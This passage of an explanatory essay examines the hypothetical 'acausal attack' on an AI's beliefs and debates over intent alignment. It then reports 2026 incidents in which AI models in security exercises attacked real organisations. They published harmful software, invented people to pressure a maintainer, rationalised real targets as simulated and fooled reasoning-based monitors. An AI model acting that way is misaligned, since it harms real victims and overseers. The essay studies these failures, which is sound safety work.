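An AI's actions affect what it observes next. Wentworth's example was AIXI, an idealised agent that uses the universal prior to choose actions that earn reward. AIXI sees the results of the actions it takes, but not of the ones it rejects. A hypothesis can therefore be right about every action AIXI has taken and wrong about all the others, and lose no weight. Similarly, Alpha may have tested its forecasts each time it ordered parts, hired builders or switched factories on and off. But if it has never released a factory that copies itself without limit, it hasn't tested its forecast for the action that matters most.

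The universal prior was already known to work badly in worlds that contain the predictor, so Wentworth expected that a better theory of such worlds would also get rid of malign hypotheses. Christiano didn't see how it would. He thought the same problem would remain if the imaginary devices called reflective oracles replaced the universal prior. In his view, the danger comes from missing feedback, because a malign hypothesis can predict correctly except on important decisions where nobody learns the right answer in time. He agreed that malign hypotheses wouldn't matter if people got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from a catastrophe.

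Wentworth replied that catastrophes weren't very relevant. If people can tell which decision is right, they can include examples in the training data, and malign hypotheses will lose their influence before the AI does anything important. Christiano answered that people must also find the right examples in advance. If they can't, knowing the right decision won't protect them the first time an AI meets a case that makes it behave catastrophically.

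The factories illustrate Christiano's point. The designers already know that Alpha shouldn't release the factories. They could build a thousand dummy factories, release them where they can do no harm, and show Alpha that no reward follows. But if Beta rewards only the release of real factories, the simulation hypothesis correctly predicts the result of every dummy release.

### What one mistake costs

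The limit on mistakes allows a disaster even when all its assumptions hold. Suppose again that Beta's program is 10 bits shorter than the one for Earth, so that until the departure Alpha is 99.9% sure it is in the simulation. Alpha releases the factories and waits for the free power. When the power doesn't come, Alpha rules out Beta's program and realises that it is on Earth. The mistake accounts for only about 10 of the 600 bits that the limit allows.

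The theorem measures how surprised Alpha is, not how much damage it does. Alpha would also lose about 10 bits if it were 99.9% sure its user would catch the 8:15 train and she caught the 8:40.

In the discussion beneath Wyeth's post, a defender of this kind of predictor cites the limit as a reason to trust it. A critic replies that a hypothesis with goals of its own can keep its total error well below the limit and wait any length of time before making a false prediction. It could also make false predictions only about actions the AI is unlikely to choose. The critic says they might pay $400 for a post explaining why the limit rules out such hypotheses.

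Beta's choice between promises and threats also affects what Alpha can learn. Wyeth argues that an AI starts to learn as soon as a promised reward fails to arrive, but that a threat may stay credible for longer. If Beta threatens to punish Alpha only for disobeying, an obedient Alpha never finds out whether the threat was real. If Alpha is on Earth, it could safely find out by disobeying, because no punishment would follow.

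### Rare moments and restarted simulations

Wyeth gives another reason to expect Alpha to learn eventually. A complete simulation hypothesis has to specify when the departure happens, which takes extra bits, so the most probable departures come at moments with short descriptions. At most 2,047 moments can have descriptions of 10 bits or fewer, because there are only that many strings of that length. About 2 million can have descriptions of 20 bits or fewer, which is less than one in 1,500 of the seconds in a century. As Alpha's history gets longer, these moments become rarer, and Alpha has seen most of them pass without a departure.

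Wyeth thinks it's fairly clear that Alpha should eventually learn it isn't in this type of simulation. But the complexity of the moments grows very slowly, so fear of Beta could influence Alpha for many years, particularly around important decisions.

As a simple model of how slow the learning could be, suppose that after *n* moments without a departure, the simulation hypothesis keeps 1/log₂ *n* of its original weight. It keeps a tenth after about a thousand moments, a twentieth after a million and a fortieth after a trillion. If it started out 1,024 times as probable as Earth, it would still be about 26 times as probable after a trillion moments, and Alpha would be 96% sure of it. If each moment lasted a second, a trillion moments would take almost 32,000 years. Under the universal prior, the decline would eventually be even slower, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions.

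Alpha would learn much faster if it expected a departure soon after every important decision. If it put the chance at 50% each time, ten important decisions without a departure would reduce odds of 1,024 to 1 in favor of the false belief to even odds. But Alpha would have to make all ten decisions without ruining its user. And if Beta changes the world only after Alpha has done what Beta wants, Alpha learns nothing by refusing.

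The rarity of important moments also doesn't help the user much, because Beta needs only one. The moment when Alpha first controls a factory that can copy itself has a short description no matter when it comes.

Wei Dai had suggested a way for Beta to stop Alpha from learning at all. Suppose Beta runs a trillion simulations, and at each important moment half of those that still match Earth's history depart from it. After ten such moments about a billion still match, and after 40 only about one does. But Beta can stop each simulation some time after it departs and use the computer for a new one, which starts from a copy of the history without any departures. About a trillion simulations then always match what Alpha has seen.

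Beta can't observe Earth, so it would need to keep an untouched simulation to copy from. A commenter on Wyeth's post suggests that the attacker might instead live in the future of Alpha's own universe, where it could reuse the records of what Alpha observed.

Restarts work best against an AI that recounts its copies at each moment. If such an AI were on Earth, it would expect a departure, see none, and conclude that it must be in one of the simulations that Beta had restarted. It would then expect a departure again with the same confidence, however many times it had already been wrong.

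Acausal attacks can't work forever against an AI that sticks to one prior over complete histories. A history can first depart from Earth's at only one moment, so the prior probabilities of all the possible first departures can't add up to more than one. For example, Alpha can't give a 1% prior probability to a first departure at each of the next 200 moments, because the total would be 200%. The probability left for later departures must eventually shrink towards zero, however many simulations Beta restarts. But the restarts could still matter for as long as the user lives.

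### Two worlds that no policy can learn

People usually learn from mistakes they survive. A trap is an action or state whose harm nobody can undo. A small example shows why learning by trial and error fails when there are traps.

In this example, two worlds look identical until Alpha makes a decision. On Earth, releasing the factories permanently ruins the user's life. In the other world, a simulation, Beta permanently ruins her life unless Alpha releases the factories. The user has 10,000 days left, each worth 1 if her life is good and 0 if it is ruined.

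| Alpha's decision | Value on Earth | Value in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Release the factories | 0 | 10,000 |
| Leave them alone | 10,000 | 0 |

An agent that knew which world it was in could get 10,000 in either. Suppose Alpha releases the factories with probability *x*. Its expected regret is 10,000*x* on Earth and 10,000(1 − *x*) in the simulation. These add up to 10,000 whatever *x* is, so Alpha's expected regret must be at least 5,000 in one of the worlds. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 5,000 in both.

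Without the trap, a wrong decision would ruin only one day, so Alpha could try either action, see what happened, and switch if necessary. It would lose at most one day out of 10,000, and its regret per day would shrink towards zero the longer the user lived. A set of worlds is learnable if a single policy can make regret per day shrink towards zero in all of them. The two worlds with traps are not learnable together, because under any policy, regret per day stays at one half or more in one of them, however long the user lives.

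A more intelligent Alpha would face the same numbers, because it has no evidence of which world it is in before it decides. Its choice has to depend on its prior. If it is 98% sure that it is in the simulation, it expects a regret of 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 from releasing the factories and 9,800 from leaving them alone. It releases them and believes that it has chosen well, but if it is on Earth, its regret is 10,000.

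Guaranteeing low regret requires assumptions about traps. Shah pointed out that the guarantees Kosoy favours need such assumptions, for example that the AI or its user already knows about any traps. People also rely on what others know. Most people who avoid poisonous mushrooms learned to do so from a warning, without ever eating one. Kosoy accepts that such assumptions are necessary and wants to state them mathematically, so that an AI can learn to avoid traps with its user's help.

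### What "systematic" could mean

Shah wrote that a well-meaning AI could in theory have a sophisticated but catastrophic plan, but that this would be quite surprising. Kosoy answered that the acausal attack shows how it could happen for systematic reasons. "Systematic" could mean that the failure comes from the AI's design rather than bad luck, that it would recur in many AIs, or that making an AI more capable wouldn't fix it.

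Kosoy's argument most strongly supports the claim about design. Shah and Kosoy discussed a bridge whose designer allows for wind and traffic but forgets resonance, in which small pushes at the right rhythm build up into a large swing. If the bridge collapses in a steady wind, the fault is in the design, even though every part may have met its specification. Similarly, the attack can work without any malfunction in Alpha's reasoning. If Beta's program really is the shorter one, Alpha's built-in preference for short hypotheses is enough for the attack to succeed.

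The failure would probably recur among copies of one AI, because copies that reason in the same way from similar evidence reach similar conclusions. A second Alpha would therefore be a poor safeguard against the first. Relatedly, Christiano said that a catastrophe would more realistically come from a first wave of AIs that all met the dangerous inputs at the same time. But testing a million copies on ordinary work might not reveal the failure, since attackers have little reason to simulate an assistant booking a train.

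It is less clear that the failure would recur across designs. Many designs might meet Kosoy's three conditions, but two of them could have priors that favour different worlds.

Kosoy argued that some limits on what an AI can know may come from how it forms beliefs, and that these limits make its competence systematically uneven. Alpha could be far better than any human at building factories but worse than a child at knowing which world it is in. Training it to be a better engineer wouldn't correct the false belief, and making it better at reasoning about other universes might make the attack more effective. This unevenness also affects whether such an AI counts as aligned.

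But Kosoy's argument doesn't rule out that some improvement could help. A more capable Alpha might learn to reason as a physical part of the world, as Kosoy thinks a Cartesian agent could. The example with two worlds shows only that ability can't replace evidence or a good prior, not which prior a very capable AI would have.

Kosoy and Shah also disagreed about how designers could find such a fault. Shah thought confidence in safety often comes from practical tests, and that a mathematical model can leave out whatever its author didn't think of, as the bridge designer left out resonance. Kosoy replied that resonance follows from the ordinary equations of motion, so a proper proof that the bridge was stable would have covered it even if nobody had thought of it. She compared building a superintelligent AI to sending a spaceship to Mars, where trial and error is too expensive and engineers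 need theory to interpret their tests on Earth.

Shah conceded that the attack is an example of how a flawed way of forming beliefs can systematically lead to an existential catastrophe. But Shah added that the first few powerful AIs might not think about simulations, and that it might be impossible to construct a simulation hypothesis convincing enough to make an AI act.

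## Is an AI that falls for the attack still aligned?

Alpha releases the factories because it is wrong about its world, and Kosoy argued that an AI's design can make such errors systematic. Alpha's motives could be good throughout. Whether it is aligned depends on whether "aligned" describes what an AI is trying to do or what it does.

### Trying to do what the user wants

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. This definition concerns only motives. Knowing everything about its user would make an assistant better, since it would rarely misjudge her wishes, but Christiano wouldn't call it more aligned.

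A phrase like "what she wants" has two readings. A visitor who wants to meet the mayor may want to meet whoever holds the office (the *de dicto* reading) or a particular woman who happens to be the mayor (the *de re* reading). Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading. The assistant that goes out for apples when its user prefers oranges is trying to do "what she wants", whatever that turns out to be. It fails the *de re* reading because the particular thing it is trying to do, buy apples, is not what she wants.

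By this definition, an honest mistake is not misalignment, however much damage it does. Christiano accepts that an aligned AI may even misjudge when to ask its user a question. He expects it to weigh how much the decision matters to her and how unsure it is of her answer against how annoying the question would be. An Alpha that doesn't ask because it is 93% sure of a yes may have made this kind of mistake.

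If Beta has attacked only Alpha's forecasts, Alpha still seems to be aligned. It is trying to do what the woman wants and expects her to be delighted. The attack on loyalties is different because Christiano's definition is about alignment with a particular person. On the *de dicto* reading, an AI can be aligned with her while mistaken about what she wants, but not while mistaken about who she is. An AI that has come to serve the simulators, like the Holy One, is not aligned with the woman at the keyboard, even if it describes its goal in the same words as before.

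Christiano admits that the definition is very imprecise, partly because it is unclear what it means for an AI to be "trying" to do something. The objective that its training rewarded is the simplest guide, but may not be what the AI is trying to achieve. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and most people don't spend their lives trying to maximise that. He finds "what she wants" even harder to define.

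### Two ways to divide the problem

Shah read the definition as a proposal for dividing the work of making AI safe into two parts, which he called motivation and competence. Researchers would first learn to build an AI that tries to help, and then make it competent enough to succeed. An older approach divides the work into definition and optimization. Researchers first define the behaviour they want from an AI, often with a function that scores outcomes, and then find a way to produce that behaviour.

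Shah preferred his own division partly because humans seem to have solved the motivation part. He could imagine a person who sincerely tried to help him, but not one who could work out the best possible behaviour for his goals. He also expected small errors in motivation to do less harm than small errors in a scoring function. A powerful optimiser may seek out the outcomes that a slightly wrong scoring function overrates, but an AI whose motivation to help is slightly off may still accept correction.

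Wei Dai pointed out a practical disadvantage of dividing the problem into motivation and competence. One team could write a good scoring function, another could build a safe optimiser, and they could then combine the two. But if a team solved the motivation part by building a perfect imitation of a kind person, there would be no obvious way to combine it with another team's solution to the competence part.

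Kosoy objected that Shah's division treats competence as a single scale, which makes good motives look sufficient at every level. On such a scale, a well-meaning AI below the human level makes silly mistakes but is too weak to cause a catastrophe, and one above the human level makes only forgivable mistakes, because people in its place would have done as badly or worse.

In practice, competence is uneven across tasks. A chess program of the 1990s could beat the world champion but couldn't hold a conversation about the game. Alpha is uneven in the same way. It built factories that people couldn't have built, so we can't excuse its mistake by saying that people would have done as badly.

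Kosoy prefers definition and optimization, but in a different form from the one Shah had criticised. She wants a mathematical statement of how well an AI must serve its user, given explicit assumptions about the world, rather than a function that scores outcomes. The limit on regret is one such statement. Shah agreed that this was significantly better than what he had meant by "definition and optimization".

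### Deceived by Beta, or partly run by it?

Kosoy used the attack to argue that a well-intentioned mistake can be hard to tell from sabotage. Alpha can be described as an honest assistant that has fallen for a trick, or as an assistant partly run by Beta. To forecast events in the simulation, Alpha works out what Beta wants and would do, and the answers determine Alpha's next step. If the forecast is detailed enough, a malicious agent is doing its planning inside Alpha.

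Shah agreed that a single action can't reveal whether an AI has good intentions and suggested that its behaviour in other situations might matter too. If somebody proved to Alpha that it was on Earth, it would stop building factories, whereas an AI that wanted what Beta wants would carry on. This supports the first description. In favour of the second, Alpha would have set about freezing the planet if Beta had wanted that instead of factories, even though its user's wishes would have been the same.

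Kosoy accepts that Alpha's motivation might count as bad under some definition of motivation. But that definition would depend in complicated ways on what happens inside Alpha, for example on how closely a forecast of Beta must resemble Beta before it counts as running Beta. She thinks it is more natural to judge an AI by what it does, so an Alpha that ruins its user has failed even if it meant well.

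Shah agreed that whether an AI has good intentions depends on how someone interprets its program. But he thought such an interpretation could still provide a lot of evidence about whether the AI was safe.

Christiano doubted that splitting the problem into definition and optimization would handle such cases any better. His example was AIXI, the idealised reward-seeking agent, which he thought could put a lot of effort into things other than reward, even when it seemed to "know" that they wouldn't bring any. He wasn't convinced that it explained much to say that AIXI has the right objective and just fails to optimise it properly. He also thought it quite likely that the AIs people build won't divide neatly into an objective and an optimiser.

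### A wrong reward function and a dangerous oracle

Kosoy also gave an example without any simulators, in which an AI uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer what its user values. Its assumptions about human behaviour are inadequate, so it infers an entirely wrong reward function and pursues that. One could say that the AI is trying to do what the user wants but is mistaken about what that is. But an AI that had the same reward function from the start, and cared nothing for the user, might behave in the same way. Kosoy asked where the line was between being wrong about what the user wants and optimising something completely unrelated.

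Shah answered that the AI, as she described it, was not aligned, though he could see that the case was fuzzy. He thought it was even clearer that the AI wasn't corrigible. He expected the answer to be fairly clear in most cases, given all the information about the situation.

Christiano's verdict is sensible but hard to reconcile with his apples example. The assistant that bought the apples had also inferred the wrong preference, yet he calls it aligned. The difference may be the size of the error or the assistant's willingness to go back for oranges, but his definition includes neither. Wei Dai had raised the same problem with a milder case, an AI that generally infers its user's wishes well but misses that she objects to cruelty towards simulated minds. Errors about values range from this to complete failure, and Dai thought that some must be too severe for anyone to say the AI was still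 trying to do what she wanted.

In one early experiment, an AI controlled a simulated robot hand and learned from people who judged videos of its attempts to grasp a ball. The judges sometimes rewarded the wrong behaviour because they thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it. Christiano warns that talk of alignment may make little sense for very limited systems. It is doubtful whether this AI had any idea of what the judges wanted, so it may not make sense to describe it as trying to please them but misunderstanding them.

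Kosoy described an extreme case in which an AI's hypotheses contain a symbol defined as whatever the user truly wants, and the AI maximises the symbol's expected value. Unless its prior connects the symbol to something about the user, this AI could do anything, yet someone could still call it aligned and treat any harm it does as an innocent mistake.

She also saw Shah's appeal to corrigibility as a concession that good intentions are not enough, since the AI would have to be corrigible as well as well-meaning. Christiano treats alignment and corrigibility as different properties. He imagined an AI that effectively pursued his long-term values and took power away from him for a while to expand faster and keep him safe. He would call that AI aligned but not corrigible.

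It is even harder to say what an AI is trying to do when it has several parts. Wei Dai imagined a perfect imitation of a person who wants to help the user. Somebody connects it to a superintelligent oracle to make it more competent. The imitation isn't very careful, and in most possible futures it asks an unsafe question, which leads the oracle to pursue something harmful and destroy the world. Dai asked whether this was a failure of motivation or of competence.

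Shah first said that the disaster was clearly a failure of competence, because the imitation didn't want to destroy the world and didn't foresee that its question would do so. Wei Dai replied that once the oracle started on the question, the system as a whole was no longer trying to do what the user wanted. Shah explained that he had been thinking only of the imitation. He said the whole system had no single motivation, but if he had to choose between competence and motivation, he would call the disaster a failure of motivation. He also couldn't say whether it was a failure of definition or of optimization.

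Christiano thought that a system made of many agents could be trying to do something, just as a single agent could. In his view, the oracle is not aligned when it receives questions that make it do harm, and the combined system is not aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such questions. Shah approximately agreed. Wei Dai pointed out that alignment would then be a property of a system in a particular situation, and asked when anyone could claim to have solved the alignment problem for a given AI.

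Alpha resembles this system if its model of Beta corresponds to the oracle. Christiano's answer then suggests that Alpha is aligned when it books trains but not when Beta's wishes decide what it does. The apple example suggested that Alpha is aligned in both cases. The definition therefore supports either conclusion, depending on whether Alpha's reasoning about Beta counts as a belief or as a second agent.

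### Which problem should researchers work on first?

The choice of definition matters partly because Christiano and Shah regard motivation as the urgent part of the problem. Shah conceded that the attack was possible but not that it was likely. As an illustration, he supposed that solving intent alignment would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 3%, and that Kosoy's programme would reduce it from 10% to 1%. He would still start with intent alignment and deal with the remaining 3% afterwards.

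Shah used coins to explain how an imperfect plan can be the better one. Suppose someone flips a fair coin 21 times, and you have to say whether there were more heads than tails. You can't see the flips, but you can try to build a machine that reports them. Machine A is easy to build and has a 1% chance of getting each flip wrong. Machine B is always right but hard to build, and you have only a 50% chance of finishing it in time.

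Machine A makes at least one error in about 19% of runs, but a single wrong report can change the majority only if the flips are split 11 to 10. Most of these errors are therefore harmless, and machine A is right about 97% of the time. If you have a 50% chance of finishing machine B and guess when you fail, you are right 75% of the time (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5). Machine B is better only if your chance of finishing it is above about 93%.

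Shah didn't intend this as a proper model of AI risk, and it leaves out the most worrying part of the attack, which is that Beta chooses where Alpha goes wrong. Machine A's errors are random and average 0.21 per run. Suppose an enemy could choose when to make the same number of errors. About 34% of runs are split 11 to 10, and one well-chosen error in any of these gives the wrong answer. The enemy could therefore ruin 21% of all runs with one error each, leaving machine A right 79% of the time, only slightly better than the attempt to build machine B.

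Kosoy replied that even an unlikely risk can be urgent if the stakes are high enough and solving it might take longer than the time available. The stakes here are as high as in other AI catastrophes. She expected a solution to take a long time because the problem didn't seem to be a standard type with standard tools, and because some people had been thinking about it for a while without finding an easy answer.

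Kosoy's points about stakes and time show that the problem shouldn't be put off just because it is unlikely. They don't answer Shah's question of why this risk is greater than the risk from an AI with bad motives, since such an AI could do just as much damage and might be just as hard to prevent.

Kosoy also had trouble seeing how to work on intent alignment separately. She listed more than a dozen features of her own AI design, such as coping with a user who gives inconsistent answers or changes her mind, and asked which were necessary for intent alignment alone. Shah thought some were just ways of building the system, and that an AI trying to help should have most of the others anyway. Kosoy didn't understand the answer, and they dropped the subject.

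*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) contains a later argument that favours Shah's priorities. If future AIs are largely scaled-up versions of current ones, researchers can test safety methods on current models, and methods that show no sign of working there will probably fail later too. It is hard to see how anyone could test defences this way against an attack that depends on a superhuman theory of other universes. Kosoy could answer that the problem needs theory because such tests are not available.

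Ranking the problems by importance also doesn't settle how many people should work on each. In the same discussion, Wei Dai and Christiano compared AI motivation with the risk that well-meaning AIs might corrupt people's values, for example by giving them more power than they can handle. Wei Dai counted about 20 full-time researchers working mostly on motivation and none on the corruption of values. Christiano thought work on motivation was about ten times as valuable, but was happy to recommend about ten people on motivation for every one on the corruption of values. By the same reasoning, someone who thought the acausal attack was a hundredth as important as bad motives could still want one researcher in a hundred to study it.

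### What "intent alignment" means now

Christiano first wrote "alignment" and later switched to "intent alignment", because other people used the shorter term more broadly. Arbital, for instance, defines AI alignment as the whole task of developing advanced AI that produces good outcomes in the real world. An Alpha that ruins its user is a failure of alignment in this broader sense, whatever its motives. But the narrower sense has become common, and one defender of the broader sense has since written that he seems to have lost the argument.

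*A Real-Life Example of an Aligned System Killing Hundreds of People*, a post from July 2026, links to *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*. The post's title would be a contradiction if "aligned" meant that an AI produced good outcomes.

*Addressing Misalignment*, an online guide, also distinguishes misalignment from mistakes, which it describes as harm from outside factors the AI couldn't have known about. Alpha's case has features of both. Alpha couldn't observe which world it was in, but it reached its conclusion using a prior its designers had given it, and the guide lists flawed specifications among the sources of misalignment.

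Other recent uses of "alignment" separate motivation from competence less sharply. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* treats alignment as a capability, whether people define it as preventing harm, following human intent or promoting well-being. On that view, an AI whose reasoning leads it to ruin its user is not fully aligned, even if it means well.

It is also unclear whose intentions count. The AI researcher Nina Rimsky considers it part of intent alignment for an AI to follow published policies, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and to put system-level instructions above the developer's and the developer's above the user's. On this view, the end user's intent is not the only one that matters, which makes it harder to defend Alpha as aligned. If its instructions forbade any irreversible step without the user's explicit approval, Alpha would be disobeying them by releasing the factories because it predicted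 she would say yes, even if it believed she would be pleased.

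## Have AI systems done harm because they took a real situation for a test?

In 2026, several AI models broke into the computers of real organisations during security exercises, and some of them wrote in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. The incidents in this section concern only one premise of the acausal attack, that an AI's belief about whether its surroundings are real changes what it does. None of them is an acausal attack, which is still a thought experiment.

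### A security exercise on the real internet

CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes a case in which a developer told AI agents that they were in a simulation but mistakenly gave them access to real systems. One agent noticed signs that it might be on the open internet, but reasoned that the systems could still be part of the exercise and kept attacking them.

The developer was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were playing capture the flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a machine to find a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the exercises.

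Three models reached real organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company and found a real one with almost the same name. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, but this never made it stop. In two of the runs it decided that the company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public software library used by programmers everywhere, expecting the fictional company in its exercise to install it. It wrote beforehand that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then dismissed the concern, partly because it took the year shown on the computers, 2026, as proof that the setting was staged. Fifteen real systems ran the software before the library removed it about an hour later. When automatic security scanners installed it, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

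The last of the three, an unreleased research model, also broke into an organisation's systems. It stopped after working out that its target was real.

In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that what they had found was simulated. One could defend Alpha in the same way, as an AI with acceptable aims and a false belief about its world. But in September, after a longer investigation that also uncovered a fourth incident, Anthropic changed its judgment. It now thinks that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated. It also regrets making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

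### Did the belief cause the harm?

If Mythos 5 attacked because it mistook a real target for a test, evidence that the target was real should have stopped it. Anthropic tested this by editing the record of the incident and rerunning the model from the edited point. When Anthropic added signs that the target was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without those signs. In one run it wrote that it was looking at either the real thing or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

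When Anthropic added a more explicit line saying that the machine was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the software by the original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

An agent that maximised expected value wouldn't need to be certain that its target was real before it stopped. Suppose winning the exercise adds 1 unit of value and attacking a real organisation subtracts 100. If there is a 5% chance that the target is real, attacking has an expected value of 1 − 5 = −4. At one point Anthropic asked Mythos 5 for this probability, and it answered 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2% at most. With these invented stakes, the expected value of attacking is zero at 1%.

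Alpha bases its plan on its estimate of how likely the simulation is, whereas Mythos 5 seems to have adjusted its estimate to suit its plan. In some cases, Mythos 5 had admitted some chance of real harm. When it faced the question of why it was continuing, it insisted in 56% of these cases that everything was certainly simulated, and it stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

Other results also suggest bias. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the responses it had received from the systems it was using, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79% of these responses came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. It was also somewhat more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic described its answer as a private note (27% against 13%).

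The research model is better evidence that a model's beliefs about reality affect what it does. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. Anthropic later re-ran it from the point where it had originally recognised a real company and backed off. It did so within ten turns in only 5.5% of runs. The researchers then wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning for it. When they wrote that the situation was real, it backed off every time. When they wrote that the internet was simulated, it never did, and with a neutral opening it backed off in 14% of runs. These openings may have worked partly as hints about what to do next, but the difference between 0% and 100% is hard to explain if the model's beliefs about its surroundings had no effect.

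Whether Opus 4.7 accessed the company's systems depended less on whether it thought the company was real than on whether it thought it had permission. When asked, it said 89% of the time that the company was real, but it also said 75% of the time that it had permission to attack. When Anthropic added a record showing that the company had existed for years, the share of runs in which the model accessed the company's systems only fell from 69% to 67%. A notice on the company's system saying that access was forbidden cut the share to 23%, and in most of those remaining runs the model only read things. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

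Instructions can also become less effective as a model keeps working. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model's activity gives it a kind of momentum, which would also help explain its one-sided reading of the evidence.

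Anthropic now asks testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"), according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The instruction applies whether or not the internet is real, but if the claim turns out to be false, as it did here, the model has to decide what else is false.

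### A second incident, and newer models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had a similar incident in July 2026. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a security test. The model failed to reach its simulated target. It submitted harmful code to a real software project and invented people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the attack failed.

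AISI then gave the model a summary of what it had done and let it continue. According to The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks didn't fall. The model often agreed that attacking would be harmful and then attacked. It also wrongly argued that real targets were simulated, but never that simulated targets were real. An honest reasoner with poor evidence would probably make some mistakes of both kinds.

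These results are less encouraging than Anthropic's, in which a plain statement stopped the model. The incidents were different, and the researchers put the correction in a different place, so it isn't clear why only Anthropic's correction worked.

Models differ in how often they behave like this. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the AISI incident, while three other models did so in 0 to 13%. In Anthropic's simulation of its own incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%.

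The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. They were right, which makes the 30% figure hard to interpret. They might have stopped if the targets had been real, or they might have called real targets simulated too. An experiment that harms nobody has to use simulated targets, and a model that notices this has a sound reason to think its actions are harmless.

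AI monitors that rely on a model's reasoning can adopt its mistaken belief that a situation is a test. Anthropic tested monitors that read this reasoning afterwards and look for reckless behaviour. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning convinced them that the environment was simulated. Other safeguards, which block dangerous actions as they happen, did catch such behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

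### How often do models suspect a test?

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The 96% measures how often the model considered this possibility, not how likely the model thought it was.

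Researchers can also look for suspicion in a model's internal activity, without relying on what it writes. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this method found suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. The model also wrote remarks about being tested about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic attributed this more to extra refusals, and to how the model worded them, than to a large change in how it thought about tests. Clear cases came mainly from extreme scenarios, such as one in which the model learned that a misaligned AI had stolen it. The 29% and 96% figures come from different methods, so they don't show that suspicion has tripled.

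Models' written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to whether they suspect a test. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working. The hardest would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the hardest that earlier models could solve this way. Recent models are also better at leaving a particular subject out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. A model with these abilities could suspect a test and act on the suspicion without mentioning it. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers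 currently believe.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. It uses a model built to produce a marker more often when a situation looks like a test. Telling the model that it was being evaluated made the marker more frequent, and telling it that it was not brought the marker close to zero in every set of questions. Telling it that it was in deployment, meaning ordinary use, had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also test a model that is in use.

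The researchers also tried to change the model's behaviour by altering its internal activity directly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies a version of this method to six publicly available models. It compares their activity during tests and natural conversations, finds the direction in which the two differ, and pushes the activity one way or the other along it. In the specially built model, a sentence in the instructions worked better than altering the activity. This shows how easily a remark about a model's surroundings can alter its behaviour, but this model was designed to react to its surroundings. The security incidents are better evidence of what ordinary models do, and in those the effect ranged from no change to the model stopping completely.

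### Where the comparison with Alpha breaks down

Claude had good reasons to expect a simulation. Anthropic had told it that it was in one, and developers run enormous numbers of tests. For example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that placed models in simulated scenarios as research assistants inside an AI company, where a model that suspected a test would have been right. In its July review, Anthropic looked at 141,006 exercise runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. Claude's suspicion rests on tests that people on Earth carry out, whereas Alpha would have to estimate the number of its simulations from a theory of what distant civilisations do.

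Claude's surroundings also contained many signs that they were real, and copies of the same model could recognise most of them. Alpha would find no such signs, because Beta's simulation matches Earth until the departure. Better reasoning might therefore have prevented Claude's attacks on the companies, but it wouldn't necessarily protect Alpha's user. But the incidents do suggest a problem that the mathematics of learning leaves out. Mythos 5 treated even surprising signs of reality as proof of how elaborate the simulation was, so almost no evidence could count against its hypothesis.

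Nobody gained from Claude's mistake, either. Nobody had planned for the partner company's connection to be open, and no agent had designed the exercise to make Claude attack those particular organisations. Someone could exploit the same weakness by telling a model that a real target is part of an exercise, but that would be ordinary deception, not an acausal attack.

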